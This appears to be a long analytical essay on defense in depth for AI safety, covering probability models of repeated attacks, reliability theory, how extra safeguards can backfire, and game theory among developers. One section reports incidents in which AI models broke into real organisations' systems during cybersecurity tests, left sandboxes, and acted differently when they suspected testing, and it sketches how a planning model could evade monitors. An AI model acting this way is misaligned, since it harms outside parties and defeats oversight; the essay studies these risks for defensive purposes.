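Suppose each independent attempt to get past a stack of defenses has a 0.1% chance of success. If failure doesn't prevent further attempts, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If the first failure prevents any further attempts, the chance stays at 0.1%.

Most systems are somewhere between these extremes. If each attempt succeeds with chance s, and each failed attempt ends the game with chance d, a searcher who never gives up will eventually succeed with probability

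s / (s + d − sd)

With s at 0.1%, it looks like this:

| Chance that a failed attempt ends the game | Chance that the searcher eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0% | 100% |

Raising d from 1% to 10% makes success nine times less likely, even though it blocks no additional attempts. Blocking an attack without telling anyone is therefore worth much less than blocking it and raising an alarm, at least against a searcher who can try again.

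To stop the search, people have to notice the attempt, understand it and make sure that the searcher can't try again. A developer that stops a misbehaving agent and then restarts the same model with the same permissions gives the model another try. A thousand copies of one model, running at the same time, might each make a first attempt before anyone reacts to any of them, which brings the risk back to 63%.

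The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, although a searcher can learn from failures. A door with three combination locks, each with 1,000 settings, has a billion possible combinations. A searcher might have to try all of them if the locks give no sign until all three are right, but would need at most 3,000 tries if each lock clicked when it was right. For the same reason, a developer may not want to tell a blocked user which layer did the blocking, even though withholding this is annoying for honest users who want to know what they did wrong.

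When failure has serious consequences, a patient searcher will make fewer attempts and wait for better odds. The 0.1% figure is then too low, because it applies to a searcher who tries at random moments.

### When an attack is worth its cost

Varian models the contest between an attacker and a defender in terms of what each side has to gain. The defender's effort x costs c per unit, and a working system is worth v to the defender. The attacker's effort y costs d per unit, and a failure is worth w to the attacker. The system holds with probability P(x − y), which depends on how far the defender is ahead. Each side looks for the point where one more unit of effort just pays for itself:

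v × P′(x − y) = c for the defender

w × P′(x − y) = d for the attacker

P′ is the extra reliability that one more unit of lead would bring. Both equations can hold only if c/v equals d/w. If c/v is smaller, so that defense costs little relative to what it protects, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep the attacker from resuming. If d/w is smaller, the defender has to make its maximum effort and the attacker keeps attacking.

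For example, suppose the system holds with probability 1 − e^−(x − y), where x is the defender's effort and y is the attacker's. Each unit of effort costs 1, the system is worth 100 to the defender, and its failure is worth 10 to the attacker. The defender puts in 4.6 units more than the attacker, and the system holds 99% of the time. One unit of attack would raise the chance of failure from 1% to 2.7%, which is worth 0.17 to the attacker but costs 1, so the attacker makes no effort, as Varian predicts.

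But this attacker has considered only a small attack. Varian assumes that each extra unit of lead helps the defender less, so each unit the attacker takes away does more damage than the one before. In the example, 4.6 units of effort would wipe out the lead and make the system fail for certain, and the attacker would gain 10. The attacker's equation gives the least profitable size of attack here, not the most profitable. An attacker limited to three units should still give up. Varian does limit each side's effort, but the comfortable result holds only if the attacker's limit is low.

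An AI agent may be willing to make many attempts, since each one can take only a few seconds of computing. Developers can still make those attempts less worthwhile. Detection makes an attempt riskier, encryption makes stolen records less useful, and alignment training aims to give the AI no reason to want the harm.

The structure of the system matters too. In a simple model of a contest, an attacker who spends a units on a part breaks it with probability a/(a + b), where b is the number of units the defender spends on it. If each side has 12 units to divide among three equally important parts, the best plan for both is to put four on each, so each part breaks half the time. The harm then happens 12.5% of the time if all three parts must break, as with three layers, and 87.5% of the time if any one is enough, as in a chain. To bring the chain's risk down to 12.5%, the defender would have to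 spend about 264 units, or 22 times as much as the attacker.

The layers perform this well only because the attacker has to split the budget. If one skill works against every layer, all 12 of the attacker's units count against each one. Each layer then breaks 75% of the time, and all three break 42% of the time.

### What models did in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into other organizations' real computer systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests in which the model had to retrieve secret data from a fictional target. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

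The models went through this gap because it seemed to lead to the data they were looking for. Nobody had planned the gap, and no enemy was looking for it. Anthropic faults the models for recklessness, meaning that they tend to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm, and for biased reasoning, meaning that they interpret the evidence in whatever way lets them continue. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were a simulation, despite clear signs that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the test with stronger signs, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

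Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realized the target was real, but that may have been luck, since it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures, partly because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

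The assessment also describes layers failing together without anyone intending it. Anthropic ran several monitors on the incidents afterwards. Its new live monitors caught the behavior reliably, but a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. The same bias that led the model to attack also caused a safeguard against the attack to fail.

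The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a separate test of Mythos 5 and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and that these affected real people and organizations. In both cases the models had an open connection, whereas OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, as noted in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

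Later models did better in Anthropic's own tests. Pogorelec reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that researchers put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, which was released in November.

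This is a large improvement, but 3.1% is an average over the testers' scenarios. The model might leave the sandbox occasionally in any scenario, or nearly always in a few. The second would be worse if those few resemble tasks that customers assign. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, so its behavior in tests is a less certain guide to its behavior in use.

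### Recklessness and planning

All of this is evidence that models go through gaps, but much weaker evidence that they search for ways to defeat the safeguards as such. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in the incidents, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. It found violations in fewer than 0.01% of the Mythos 5.1 outputs it monitored, and these too were aimed at completing the user's task.

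A model recklessly pursuing a task searches in a limited way, because it tries only routes that seem to lead to its goal and finds only the holes on those routes. It has no particular reason to hide failed attempts or wait until all the layers are weak at once, so monitors have a good chance of catching it. People can also reduce the pressure on the model to search. Anthropic says that before the incidents it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. An agent that is given an impossible task and has a way out of its sandbox will have tried everything permitted before it tries to leave.

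A planned search would target the safeguards themselves. The model would collect information about the monitors, behave well whenever it might be in a test, and act only when it expected every layer to fail. The full maximum then applies, and a visible failed attempt is very unlikely.

Recklessness can still be dangerous at high volume. If a model breaks a rule in one output in 10,000 and produces 100 million outputs, it breaks rules 10,000 times, and some of those violations may happen where every other layer also has a gap. But these are still closer to accidents than to an opponent's choices, and a developer can estimate how often they happen by counting, as long as the counts come from the tasks the model actually does.

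Counting is much less useful for ruling out a planned search. Anthropic's review covered 481 million transcripts, but its first stage looked for signs of internet access, so it would have missed a plan that didn't involve going online. If monitoring finds no evasion of oversight, there may have been none, or the evasion may have worked. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more readily when told that outside observers wouldn't see its answers, which is weak evidence that its statements depended on the audience. None of this shows that current models plan against their safeguards, and recklessness explains the incidents well enough. But if a safety argument relies on the absence of a planner, a clean monitoring record isn't enough to establish that absence. The developer also needs evidence that the model couldn't carry out such a plan, or that it behaves just as well when it believes nobody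 is watching.

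## Choosing between one strong safeguard and several weaker ones

A developer with money for one more month of safety work could improve a safeguard that already works well, fix a weak one or build a new one. The best choice depends partly on whether the safeguards form a chain or a stack.

### Where the next unit of work helps most

In 1969 the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed measuring the importance of a part by how much the reliability of the whole system changes when that part's reliability changes slightly. This measure is a partial derivative, and it is easy to calculate when the parts fail independently.

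Suppose one part fails 10% of the time and another 50%. In a chain both have to work, so the system works 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%, of the time. Cutting the better part's failure rate by one percentage point raises this to 45.5%, while cutting the worse part's by one point raises it to 45.9%. So in a chain, the developer should work on the weakest part.

Suppose a stack has two layers that fail independently, one 10% of the time and the other 50%. Harm occurs only if both fail, which happens 5% of the time. Cutting the better layer's failure rate from 10% to 9% lowers the risk to 4.5%, while cutting the worse layer's from 50% to 49% lowers it only to 4.9%. A one-point improvement to the better layer reduces the risk five times as much because it helps whenever the worse layer fails, which is half the time. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* gives the general result for two layers, which is that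 the importance of one layer equals the chance that the other fails.

If two independent layers fail 10% and 50% of the time, the total risk is 5%. Going from 10% to 9% is probably harder than going from 50% to 49%, because it removes a tenth of a layer's failures rather than a fiftieth. Halving either rate cuts the total risk to 2.5%, so if halving costs the same for both layers, the developer can choose either. If the worse layer is full of obvious faults, the developer should start there. In general, the next dollar should go wherever it removes the largest fraction of a layer's failures.

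The same reasoning helps a developer decide how many layers to build. Suppose a new layer at first stops nothing, and halving its failure rate costs $1 million the first time, $2 million the second and $4 million the third. With $7 million, a developer can halve one layer's failure rate three times, which leaves a risk of 12.5%, or halve the failure rates of seven layers once each, which leaves 0.8%. But if each layer costs $3 million to set up and each halving then costs $1 million, spending the same $7 million on one layer leaves a risk of 6.25%, while splitting it between two leaves 50%. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) describes both patterns. Returns diminish in nuclear deterrence, for example, where a country's thousandth warhead adds much less than its tenth, but a team with a single researcher may do better to concentrate on one layer.

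When layers overlap, the developer should look at their joint failures. In the earlier example, an input filter missed 500 of 10,000 dangerous requests, and an output filter missed 150 of those 500. If the developer fixes 100 of the input filter's misses at random, the number of requests that both filters miss falls from 150 to about 120. If the developer picks the 100 from the joint misses, it falls to 50. The input filter's own miss rate falls from 5% to 4% either way, so a developer who tracks only that rate won't see the difference.

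In the chain, perfecting the worse part would raise the system's reliability from 45% to 90%, while perfecting the better one would raise it only to 50%. In the stack, perfecting either layer would remove the whole risk, which is why a single very strong safeguard is attractive.

### A main line with fallbacks

Yudkowsky argues for one strong safeguard, but doesn't reject layers. In the MIRI dialogue, the philanthropist wants to encrypt a password file and hide the key elsewhere on the computer, so that an attacker has to steal two things. The security expert asks whether seven keys in seven hiding places would be better still. The philanthropist feels this is silly but can't explain why.

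The expert explains that the thefts aren't independent. Someone who has read the file and the first key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and can use it to get the other keys. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting the first key and then a 95% chance of getting each further one. The attacker's chance of getting all seven is 0.1 × 0.95^6, or 7.4%. If the thefts were independent, each with a 10% chance, it would be one in ten million. The extra keys may even help the attacker, because each hiding place needs its own code, and the code that hides the fourth key may contain the bug that exposes the disk.

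A professional would store a hash of each password instead. A hash is the result of a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. Someone who reads the disk still has to reverse the hash or guess the password. The expert likes this solution because the argument for the system's safety no longer assumes that nobody can read the file. The firm with the coding agent could do something similar by giving the agent invented customer records to test its code on, so that it has no real records to leak.

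The expert says that besides hashing passwords, the system should block access to the password file, in case the hash has a secret weakness, and add a "salt", a random string hashed together with the password. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* explains that an attacker may already have a table of hashes for common passwords such as "rainbow", but it won't include the hash of "Q4bLrainbow".

A security expert may use several lines of defense, but objects to a series of weak ones when nobody really expects any of them to hold. An amateur might encrypt a message with twenty homemade codes in a row, assuming that at least one is unbreakable, but even an intern at the US National Security Agency would quickly break them all. The expert wants a main defense that should hold by itself for simple reasons, with fallbacks that don't make the system harder to understand or easier to attack. However, a defense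 that relies on two true assumptions is better than a simpler one that relies on a false assumption.

A single strong safeguard also fails if an attacker can get around it. An example on Arbital describes a builder who keeps a password-checking program in a fortress, behind a door with twelve locks, and has a mathematical proof that the program only ever answers "Yep" or "Nope". But the program compares passwords one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first letter is right. An attacker who times the answers can work out the password letter by letter. Adding more locks wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker never needs to open the door. A main line of defense has to cover every route, which is hard for one safeguard to do.

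Arbital's main safeguard for advanced AI is to build a system that doesn't want to hurt people. Locking the system in a concrete bunker may be a sensible precaution in case that safeguard fails, but nobody should rely on the bunker. Arbital proposes an "Omni Test" of whether an AI would hurt us if it knew everything and could do anything. An AI that fails the test is the wrong one to build, even if it is too weak to do harm today, because it may look for a way to do so. The same idea applies to searches, which should never be run if they would hurt people by succeeding. Arbital doubts that people could ever contain a superintelligent AI that opposed them, so it advises against creating one.

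This comparison is weak because programmers can choose a hash function that experts have spent years trying to break, while no one has an equally well-tested way to give an AI good motives. Arbital accepts that nobody knows how to solve the whole problem yet, and tells researchers to presume that their next idea is flawed. Developers also can't run the Omni Test, because nobody can make a model omnipotent to see what it does.

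A well-tested main line of defense can also fail. Barak notes in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that people knew of weaknesses in the hash function MD5 in 1996 and that practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems still used it as late as 2020. Those attacks, which produced different files with the same hash, defeated some protections that relied on MD5, although they didn't reveal passwords.

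### The case for several layers

Millidge argues in *The solution to alignment is many not one* that practical safety never comes from a perfect barrier. Engineers don't try to build indestructible bridges. A proof that code is secure holds only if the machine behaves as the proof assumes, and it doesn't stop someone from talking an employee into giving them access. Every usable method could fail somehow, so Millidge thinks the possibility of failure is no reason to reject one. It is better to ask how much a method improves the odds for the resources it requires, how strongly its failures correlate with those of other methods, and whether it covers their weaknesses.

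Barak gives another reason not to wait for one strong safeguard. He expects companies to be using AI agents in high-stakes work already by the time a superhuman safety researcher exists, so he doesn't share the hope that an AI scientist will solve alignment before powerful AI is widely deployed. A brilliant idea would also need infrastructure to be useful, just as discovering software flaws protects no one if computers can't receive secure updates.

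A layer can be valuable even if it rarely stops anything. Barak quotes the computer scientist Butler Lampson, who used to say that the alarm, rather than the lock, protects a house from burglars. Someone trying to get a forbidden answer out of a model has to succeed only once, but they stay unnoticed only if every query escapes detection.

Suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and an attacker tries 20 times. If the attempts are independent, the attacker has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of getting at least one answer. A monitor that detects only 10% of attempts has the same 88% chance of detecting at least one of the 20. A weak monitor can therefore be more useful than a model that refuses most dangerous requests, as long as somebody responds in time and the monitor doesn't miss all 20 attempts for the same reason.

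Alarms also suit questions that most people ask for good reasons. If 90% of the people asking something about biology are harmless, refusing everyone denies them all an answer, while flagging the question only takes up an investigator's time. One reply to *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* argues that misuse by customers is a small part of the risk, and that detection matters mainly because catching an AI scheming might change what organizations do.

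OscarD lists further advantages of layers. They can slow an attacker down, and they can make use of people with different skills. They also cover different threats. Screening orders for synthetic DNA won't stop a natural pandemic, for example, and watching for diseases that jump from animals won't stop an engineered one. (Those two measures stand on different routes, so neither backs up the other. Both are necessary, as in a chain.)

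One commenter on OscarD's post objects that six children in a row in front of a tank are not defense in depth. Another says that safety engineers want a second barrier even when the first is excellent, so they don't treat defense in depth as a choice between many leaky barriers and one good one. OscarD replies that budgets are limited. That is true, but the commenter is describing what a finished system should have, while OscarD is asking what to pay for next.

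The two sides partly agree. Millidge's list of methods starts with getting the AI not to want to hurt people, and Yudkowsky wants fallbacks. Neither sees much value in layers that all fail together. Both could accept the form of a plan that Anthropic published in 2025. The plan is to train the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, then audit it at several points with many methods in parallel.

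Even good audits leave some faults for the main safeguard to prevent. Suppose half of all training attempts produce a sound model, 45% produce one with a fault that the audits can detect, and 5% produce one with a fault that they can't. If a developer retrains until the audits find nothing, 5 out of every 55 models that pass, or about 9%, will have a hidden fault. The audits reduce the share of faulty models from 50% to 9%, but repeating them won't reduce it further. Doing so would take better training or an audit that detects faults the current ones miss.

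The remaining disagreement is about what to do while the main safeguard is unreliable. Millidge would rely heavily on the weaker ones. Arbital, borrowing from computer security, advises against letting the fate of the world depend on a system that has to be unhackable. OscarD would much prefer one strong, simple argument for the safety of a superintelligence to many fuzzy ones, but admits that a strong one is hard to find and may contain flaws nobody has noticed. OscarD also worries that researchers will keep building small layers because the main problem is so hard. That seems a real danger, though researchers would also do this if they lacked good ideas for the main safeguard.

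### How an extra layer can lower safety

An extra layer can do harm as well as waste money. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at US nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the facilities less secure, for three reasons: common-mode errors, shirking and overcompensation.

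A common-mode error is a fault in one component that disables all of them. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) retells Sagan's example of aircraft engines. A second engine keeps the plane flying if the first one stops, but it also adds another chance of a fire that destroys the plane. Suppose each engine has a 1% chance of stopping and a one in 100,000 chance of catching fire. The chance of losing the plane is then about 0.012% with two engines, 0.003% with three and 0.004% with four. The fourth engine increases the risk of fire by more than it reduces the risk of every engine stopping. For guards, the equivalent of a fire is an insider who helps the attackers. For AI, it might be the takeover of a monitor with access to every machine it watches, since whoever took it over would get that access too.

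Shirking means that people take less care when they know others are checking. In Sagan's illustration, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, tried milder assumptions, in which each new guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. If the guards succeed or fail independently and one success is enough, the whole force does this well:

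| Guards | Each new guard subtracts 15 points | Each multiplies by 0.85 | Each multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

With Sagan's numbers, a third guard is slightly harmful and a sixth disastrous, while with Bunn's, extra guards are useful or nearly harmless. Nobody had public data on which column was closest to the truth. Bunn finds Sagan's column implausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, and adds that more guards can make each one more effective. Guards who expect to be outgunned may run away, and a larger force makes it possible to require two people wherever a single traitor could cause a catastrophe. Bunn suggests measuring the effect with mock attacks, but notes that guards who normally shirk may stop during a drill because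 they know it is one. A developer that tests its human reviewers with staged incidents has the same problem.

Whether a second safeguard helps depends on how much less careful it makes the people operating the first. Suppose a human reviewer misses 5% of an AI agent's harmful actions, and the developer adds an automated monitor that independently misses 20%. If the reviewer stays as careful as before, only 1% of harmful actions get past both. But if the reviewer starts to rely on the monitor and misses 30%, then 6% get past both, which is worse than the original reviewer alone. The monitor stops helping once the reviewer misses 25%. If the two tend to miss the same actions, so that the monitor misses 60% of whatever gets past the reviewer, that threshold falls to about 8%, and a slight loss of attention cancels the monitor's benefit.

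Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, works out how much people relax if they weigh effort against punishment. Each of n checkers chooses a chance ε of missing an error. A lower ε costs more effort, written c(ε), and everyone suffers a penalty B if the system crashes. If the chance that there is an error to find is π, each checker minimizes

π × εⁿ × B + c(ε)

while taking the other checkers' miss rates as given. When more checkers join, each one's effort matters less, so each chooses a higher ε. The total risk π × εⁿ falls only if the effort saved by further relaxing shrinks fast enough as ε rises. In Cheng's terms, a 1% rise in ε must reduce the marginal saving by more than 1%.

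In the borderline case, every halving of the miss rate takes the same effort. If one checker working alone would choose to miss 5% of errors, two would each miss 22% and three would each miss 37%, so the chance that they all miss an error stays at 5%. If each halving takes less effort than the one before, adding checkers makes the system worse. Cheng's model applies to people rather than software, because installing a second filter doesn't make the first one less accurate. But the engineers who set the first filter's threshold might loosen it to reduce false alarms, because they expect the second to catch what it misses.

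Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that shirking helped cause the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which apparently had switches installed upside down even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. The reviewers might have missed the switches for some other reason, however. Norman also adds to Sagan's list the problem that conscientious workers get around safeguards that stop them from doing their jobs, for example by propping open locked doors or writing down long passwords. Similarly, an engineer with a deadline might give an AI agent blanket permission because approving each action takes too long.

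Overcompensation means taking more risks because the system seems safer. If a new monitor halves the chance of harm on each task, but the developer responds by giving the agent three times as many dangerous tasks, the expected number of harmful outcomes rises by half. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation of a guard force, overcompensation alone didn't cause security to decline, but it left the system more vulnerable to insiders, who did cause a decline. Security rose at first, then fell before reaching its target, because managers kept hiring guards without increasing their capacity to vet them, and responded to the decline by hiring more.

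Layers can also interfere with one another even when everyone does their job. Cato Institute's *Nuclear Power Regulation* gives the example of insulation that protects workers from hot pipes but hides cracks from inspectors. An AI developer might make a similar mistake by training a model until its written reasoning looks harmless, which could leave the monitor that reads this reasoning with nothing to find. Complexity can also help an attacker directly. In 1926 the designers of the German Enigma cipher machine added a reflector that sent each letter back through the wheels. This made the cipher more complicated, but it also meant that no letter could be encrypted as itself, which greatly helped codebreakers.

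In the Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson says that the most successful complex systems of the past were simple, and gives nuclear bombs as the example. Engineers prevented accidental detonation with simple mechanical devices and three principles: isolation, incompatibility and inoperability. Roughly, isolation kept stray electricity away from the detonator, incompatibility required an arming signal that no accident would produce, and inoperability made the bomb fail safely if damage threatened the isolation. These are still several layers, but they are few and easy to understand, and they work in different ways.

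### Matching the defense to the threat

Whether to strengthen one safeguard or build several depends on how failures arise, whether the layers share weaknesses, and whether the AI is becoming more capable. Even a small chance that all the layers fail together can make a single safeguard the better choice. The earlier stack of three layers, with a 1% chance of common-cause failure, had a total risk of 1.1%, so one safeguard that fails 1% of the time would be slightly safer.

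Growing model capability matters most when something is searching for gaps in the safeguards. Barak's proposal to reserve a fixed share of computing power for safety would let monitoring grow along with the models, but that helps only if the monitors improve as fast as the models' ability to fool them. When failures are accidental, more capable models mainly bring new uses and larger consequences, so old failure rates may no longer apply.

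A developer who can't tell which row of the table applies should choose based on whether the harm can be undone. If people can notice and repair it, it is reasonable to start with the accident rows and watch for signs of a search. If nobody can undo it, the last row is the safer assumption.

| Source of failure | Holes | Capability | What this favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Separate | Fixed | Several inexpensive layers, with new work going wherever it removes the largest fraction of a layer's failures |
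| Accident | Separate | Growing | Several layers, with new joint tests for each model and each new use |
| Accident | Shared | Fixed | Removing the shared cause, or adding one layer of a different kind |
| Accident | Shared | Growing | Removing the shared cause before giving the model wider access |
| Search | Separate | Fixed | Several different layers with alarms, and an end to further attempts after the first detection |
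| Search | Separate | Growing | Layers that give warning and buy time while the developer builds a stronger main line |
| Search | Shared | Fixed | One layer clearly beyond the searcher's ability, or a design that removes the shared assumption |
| Search | Shared | Growing | A system with no motive to search, with fallbacks behind it, and no deployment where the harm would be irreversible until there is good evidence for that main line |

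## Working out whose effort counts when several developers share a risk

A developer can divide its own safety budget as it likes, but it doesn't control its rivals' budgets. If one company's model could cause a disaster for everyone, the other companies' safety depends on how careful that company is. Companies may also be tempted to wait for a rival's research if it could make every model safer. Varian developed his model of the total-effort, best-shot and weakest-link rules to study incentives like these.

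### Two developers and one disaster

Suppose the same disaster would hurt two AI developers. Developer i gains vᵢ if the disaster doesn't happen and pays cᵢ for each unit of safety effort xᵢ. The chance of safety is P(F), where F combines the two efforts under one of the three rules. Each developer chooses its own effort to maximize

P(F) × vᵢ − cᵢ × xᵢ

Under the total-effort rule, a developer keeps adding effort until one more unit is worth exactly what it costs:

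vᵢ × P′(x₁ + x₂) = cᵢ

Here P′ is the extra safety that one more unit of F would bring. If P = 1 − e^−F, each unit of F removes about 63% of the remaining risk. P′ then equals e^−F, which is also the chance of disaster, and the developer stops when that chance falls to cᵢ/vᵢ. A developer whose value-cost ratio vᵢ/cᵢ is 20 stops when the risk is 5%, and one whose ratio is 4 stops at 25%. We call the first developer careful and the second less careful, although a high ratio may only mean that safety work costs that company little.

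Under total effort, where safety depends on the sum of the developers' efforts, the careful developer does all the safety work because it wants 95% safety and the less careful one is content with 75%. The careful developer also does all the work under best shot, where only the largest effort counts, because a smaller effort by the other developer would add nothing.

Under the weakest-link rule, neither developer wants to do more than the other. The less careful one stops at 75%, so the more careful one stops there too. They could also both settle at any lower level, down to zero. If each expects the other to stop at 40%, for example, neither gains by doing more. Varian considers 75% the likely outcome, since both developers prefer it to the lower levels.

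Adding the two developers' gains shows what would be best for them together. In this example, their values are 20 and 4, and each unit of effort costs 1. Under total effort or best shot, one more unit from either developer costs 1 and protects a value of 24, so they should stop at a risk of 1/24. Under weakest link, raising the minimum by one unit takes a unit from both and costs 2, so they should stop at 2/24. These figures leave out losses to everyone else. The last column of the table includes them, assuming that outsiders would lose 976 in the disaster, for a total loss of 1,000.

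| Rule | Each developer acts alone | Best for the two developers | Best for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 95% safety, all from the careful developer | 95.8% | 99.9% |
| Best shot | 95% safety, all from the careful developer | 95.8% | 99.9% |
| Weakest link | At most 75%, set by the less careful developer | 91.7% | 99.8% |

When losses to outsiders are counted, the risk is 50 times too high under total effort and at least 125 times too high under weakest link. The gap between what a company loses and what the world loses can therefore matter more than the choice of rule. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes the same gap, in which a developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the competitive disadvantage while the benefits go to society at large.

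Under weakest link, the careful developer has a reason to help its rival. If both moved from 75% to 91.7%, the careful developer would gain about 2.2 and the rival would lose about 0.4, so both would be better off if the careful developer paid the rival 1. The careful developer could also give away its safety tools. If the tools halved the rival's cost per unit of effort, the rival's ratio would rise from 4 to 8, and safety could reach 87.5%.

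### Unequal developers and equal ones

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. He found that people undersupply a shared good considerably less under the weakest-link rule, and more under best shot, than in the ordinary case where contributions add up. In the example, weakest link falls nearly 17 percentage points short of what would be best for the two developers, and the other rules fall short by less than one.

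The results are compatible, because the shortfall in the example comes from the difference between the developers. Suppose instead that there are ten developers, all with a ratio of 20. Under weakest link each is willing to go to 95% if the others do. That is also the best level for the ten together, since raising the minimum costs ten times as much as one developer's unit and is worth ten times as much. Nobody can free-ride, because a developer that slacks off lowers its own safety too. Under total effort or best shot, safety again stops at 95%, but the best level for the group is 99.5%, so the risk is ten times too high. Free-riding is the main problem under those two rules, while weakest link suffers from inequality. (In Varian's model total effort and best shot come out alike, so the example can't show Hirshleifer's ranking of those two.)

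Hirshleifer (1985) corrected the weakest-link diagram in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, where people's preference curves had the wrong shape. The paper's argument about where the contributors end up is still valid.

Varian's treatment of best shot also needs correcting, because either developer might end up doing the work, not only the one with the highest ratio, as Varian says. Suppose the less careful developer has a ratio of 10 instead of 4 and has already produced 90% safety. Under total effort, the careful developer would add enough to reach 95%. Under best shot, it would have to do the whole job from the start, which takes about 3 units of effort, for a gain of five percentage points that is worth only 1 unit. It therefore does nothing, and safety stays at 90%. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, also find that goods of roughly the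 best-shot type typically have several possible outcomes. One lab's decent alignment method could thus discourage a more careful lab from developing an excellent one.

Adding developers lowers safety under weakest link and raises it under total effort. Suppose nine developers in ten have a ratio of 20, and the tenth has a ratio of 2 and stops at 50% safety. With a single developer picked at random, safety averages 90.5%. With ten picked at random, there is a 65% chance that at least one is careless, and average safety under weakest link is at most 66%. The ten also almost certainly include a careful developer, so new entrants help under total effort. A growing AI industry could therefore become better at solving shared technical problems and worse at preventing disasters that any one company can cause.

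The order in which developers act also matters. Under weakest link, a developer that goes first knows that the second will match it up to the second's own limit. Neither has to guess, so safety reaches 75%, the best of the possible outcomes. Under total effort, acting in sequence never raises safety and can lower it. If the careful developer goes first and its rival has a ratio of 10, the careful developer can do nothing and leave the rival to supply 90%. This is worth 18 to the careful developer, compared with 16 if it did the work itself. Varian advises making the party with the lower ratio go first in this case, because it will contribute nothing and the other will then supply the full 95%.

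### What people do in experiments

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory by having people choose how much to contribute to a shared good. When players moved in sequence, the results strongly confirmed the predictions for all three rules, with the least free-riding under weakest link and the most under best shot. When players moved simultaneously, they made only partial progress toward the ideal.

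Larger groups did much worse. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes an experiment that Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil published in 1990. Students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. Each student received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

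The students' choices varied widely at first but fell quickly, and within ten rounds 72% had reached the lowest effort. The experimenters then made effort free, and by the fifth round 96% chose 7, the highest effort. When they restored the cost, 84% of the students were back at the lowest effort within five rounds. Students who stayed in the same pairs did far better, with 90% at the highest effort within seven rounds.

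Choosing high effort is riskier in a larger group. Suppose a student thinks that each of the others will choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is worthwhile only if the chance that all of them choose 7 is above 50%. With one partner, the student needs to be just over 50% sure of that partner, but with 15 others who decide independently, the student needs to be more than 95% sure of each. Similarly, a developer can want a safe outcome, believe that its rivals want it too, and still hold back because one of them might not make the effort.

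Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, report that other researchers repeatedly found the same collapse, but they don't think such failures are the norm inside or outside the laboratory. Groups do better when high effort earns a larger reward, when effort costs less and when they have more rounds to experiment. In a related two-player game, the failures disappeared when both players could talk beforehand. These findings give some hope for AI companies, whose staff can talk, publish plans and watch one another for years. But unlike the students, companies are tempted to cut corners because doing so may win them their rivals' customers.

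Setting an example helps less than one might hope. In *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt (2013) let one member of each four-person group choose publicly before the rest. Some groups did well, but most remained inefficient, and it made no difference whether the leader had volunteered. The researchers blame the failures mainly on leaders rather than followers. A lab that hopes to start a "race to the top" by setting high standards for itself shouldn't count on the others to follow.

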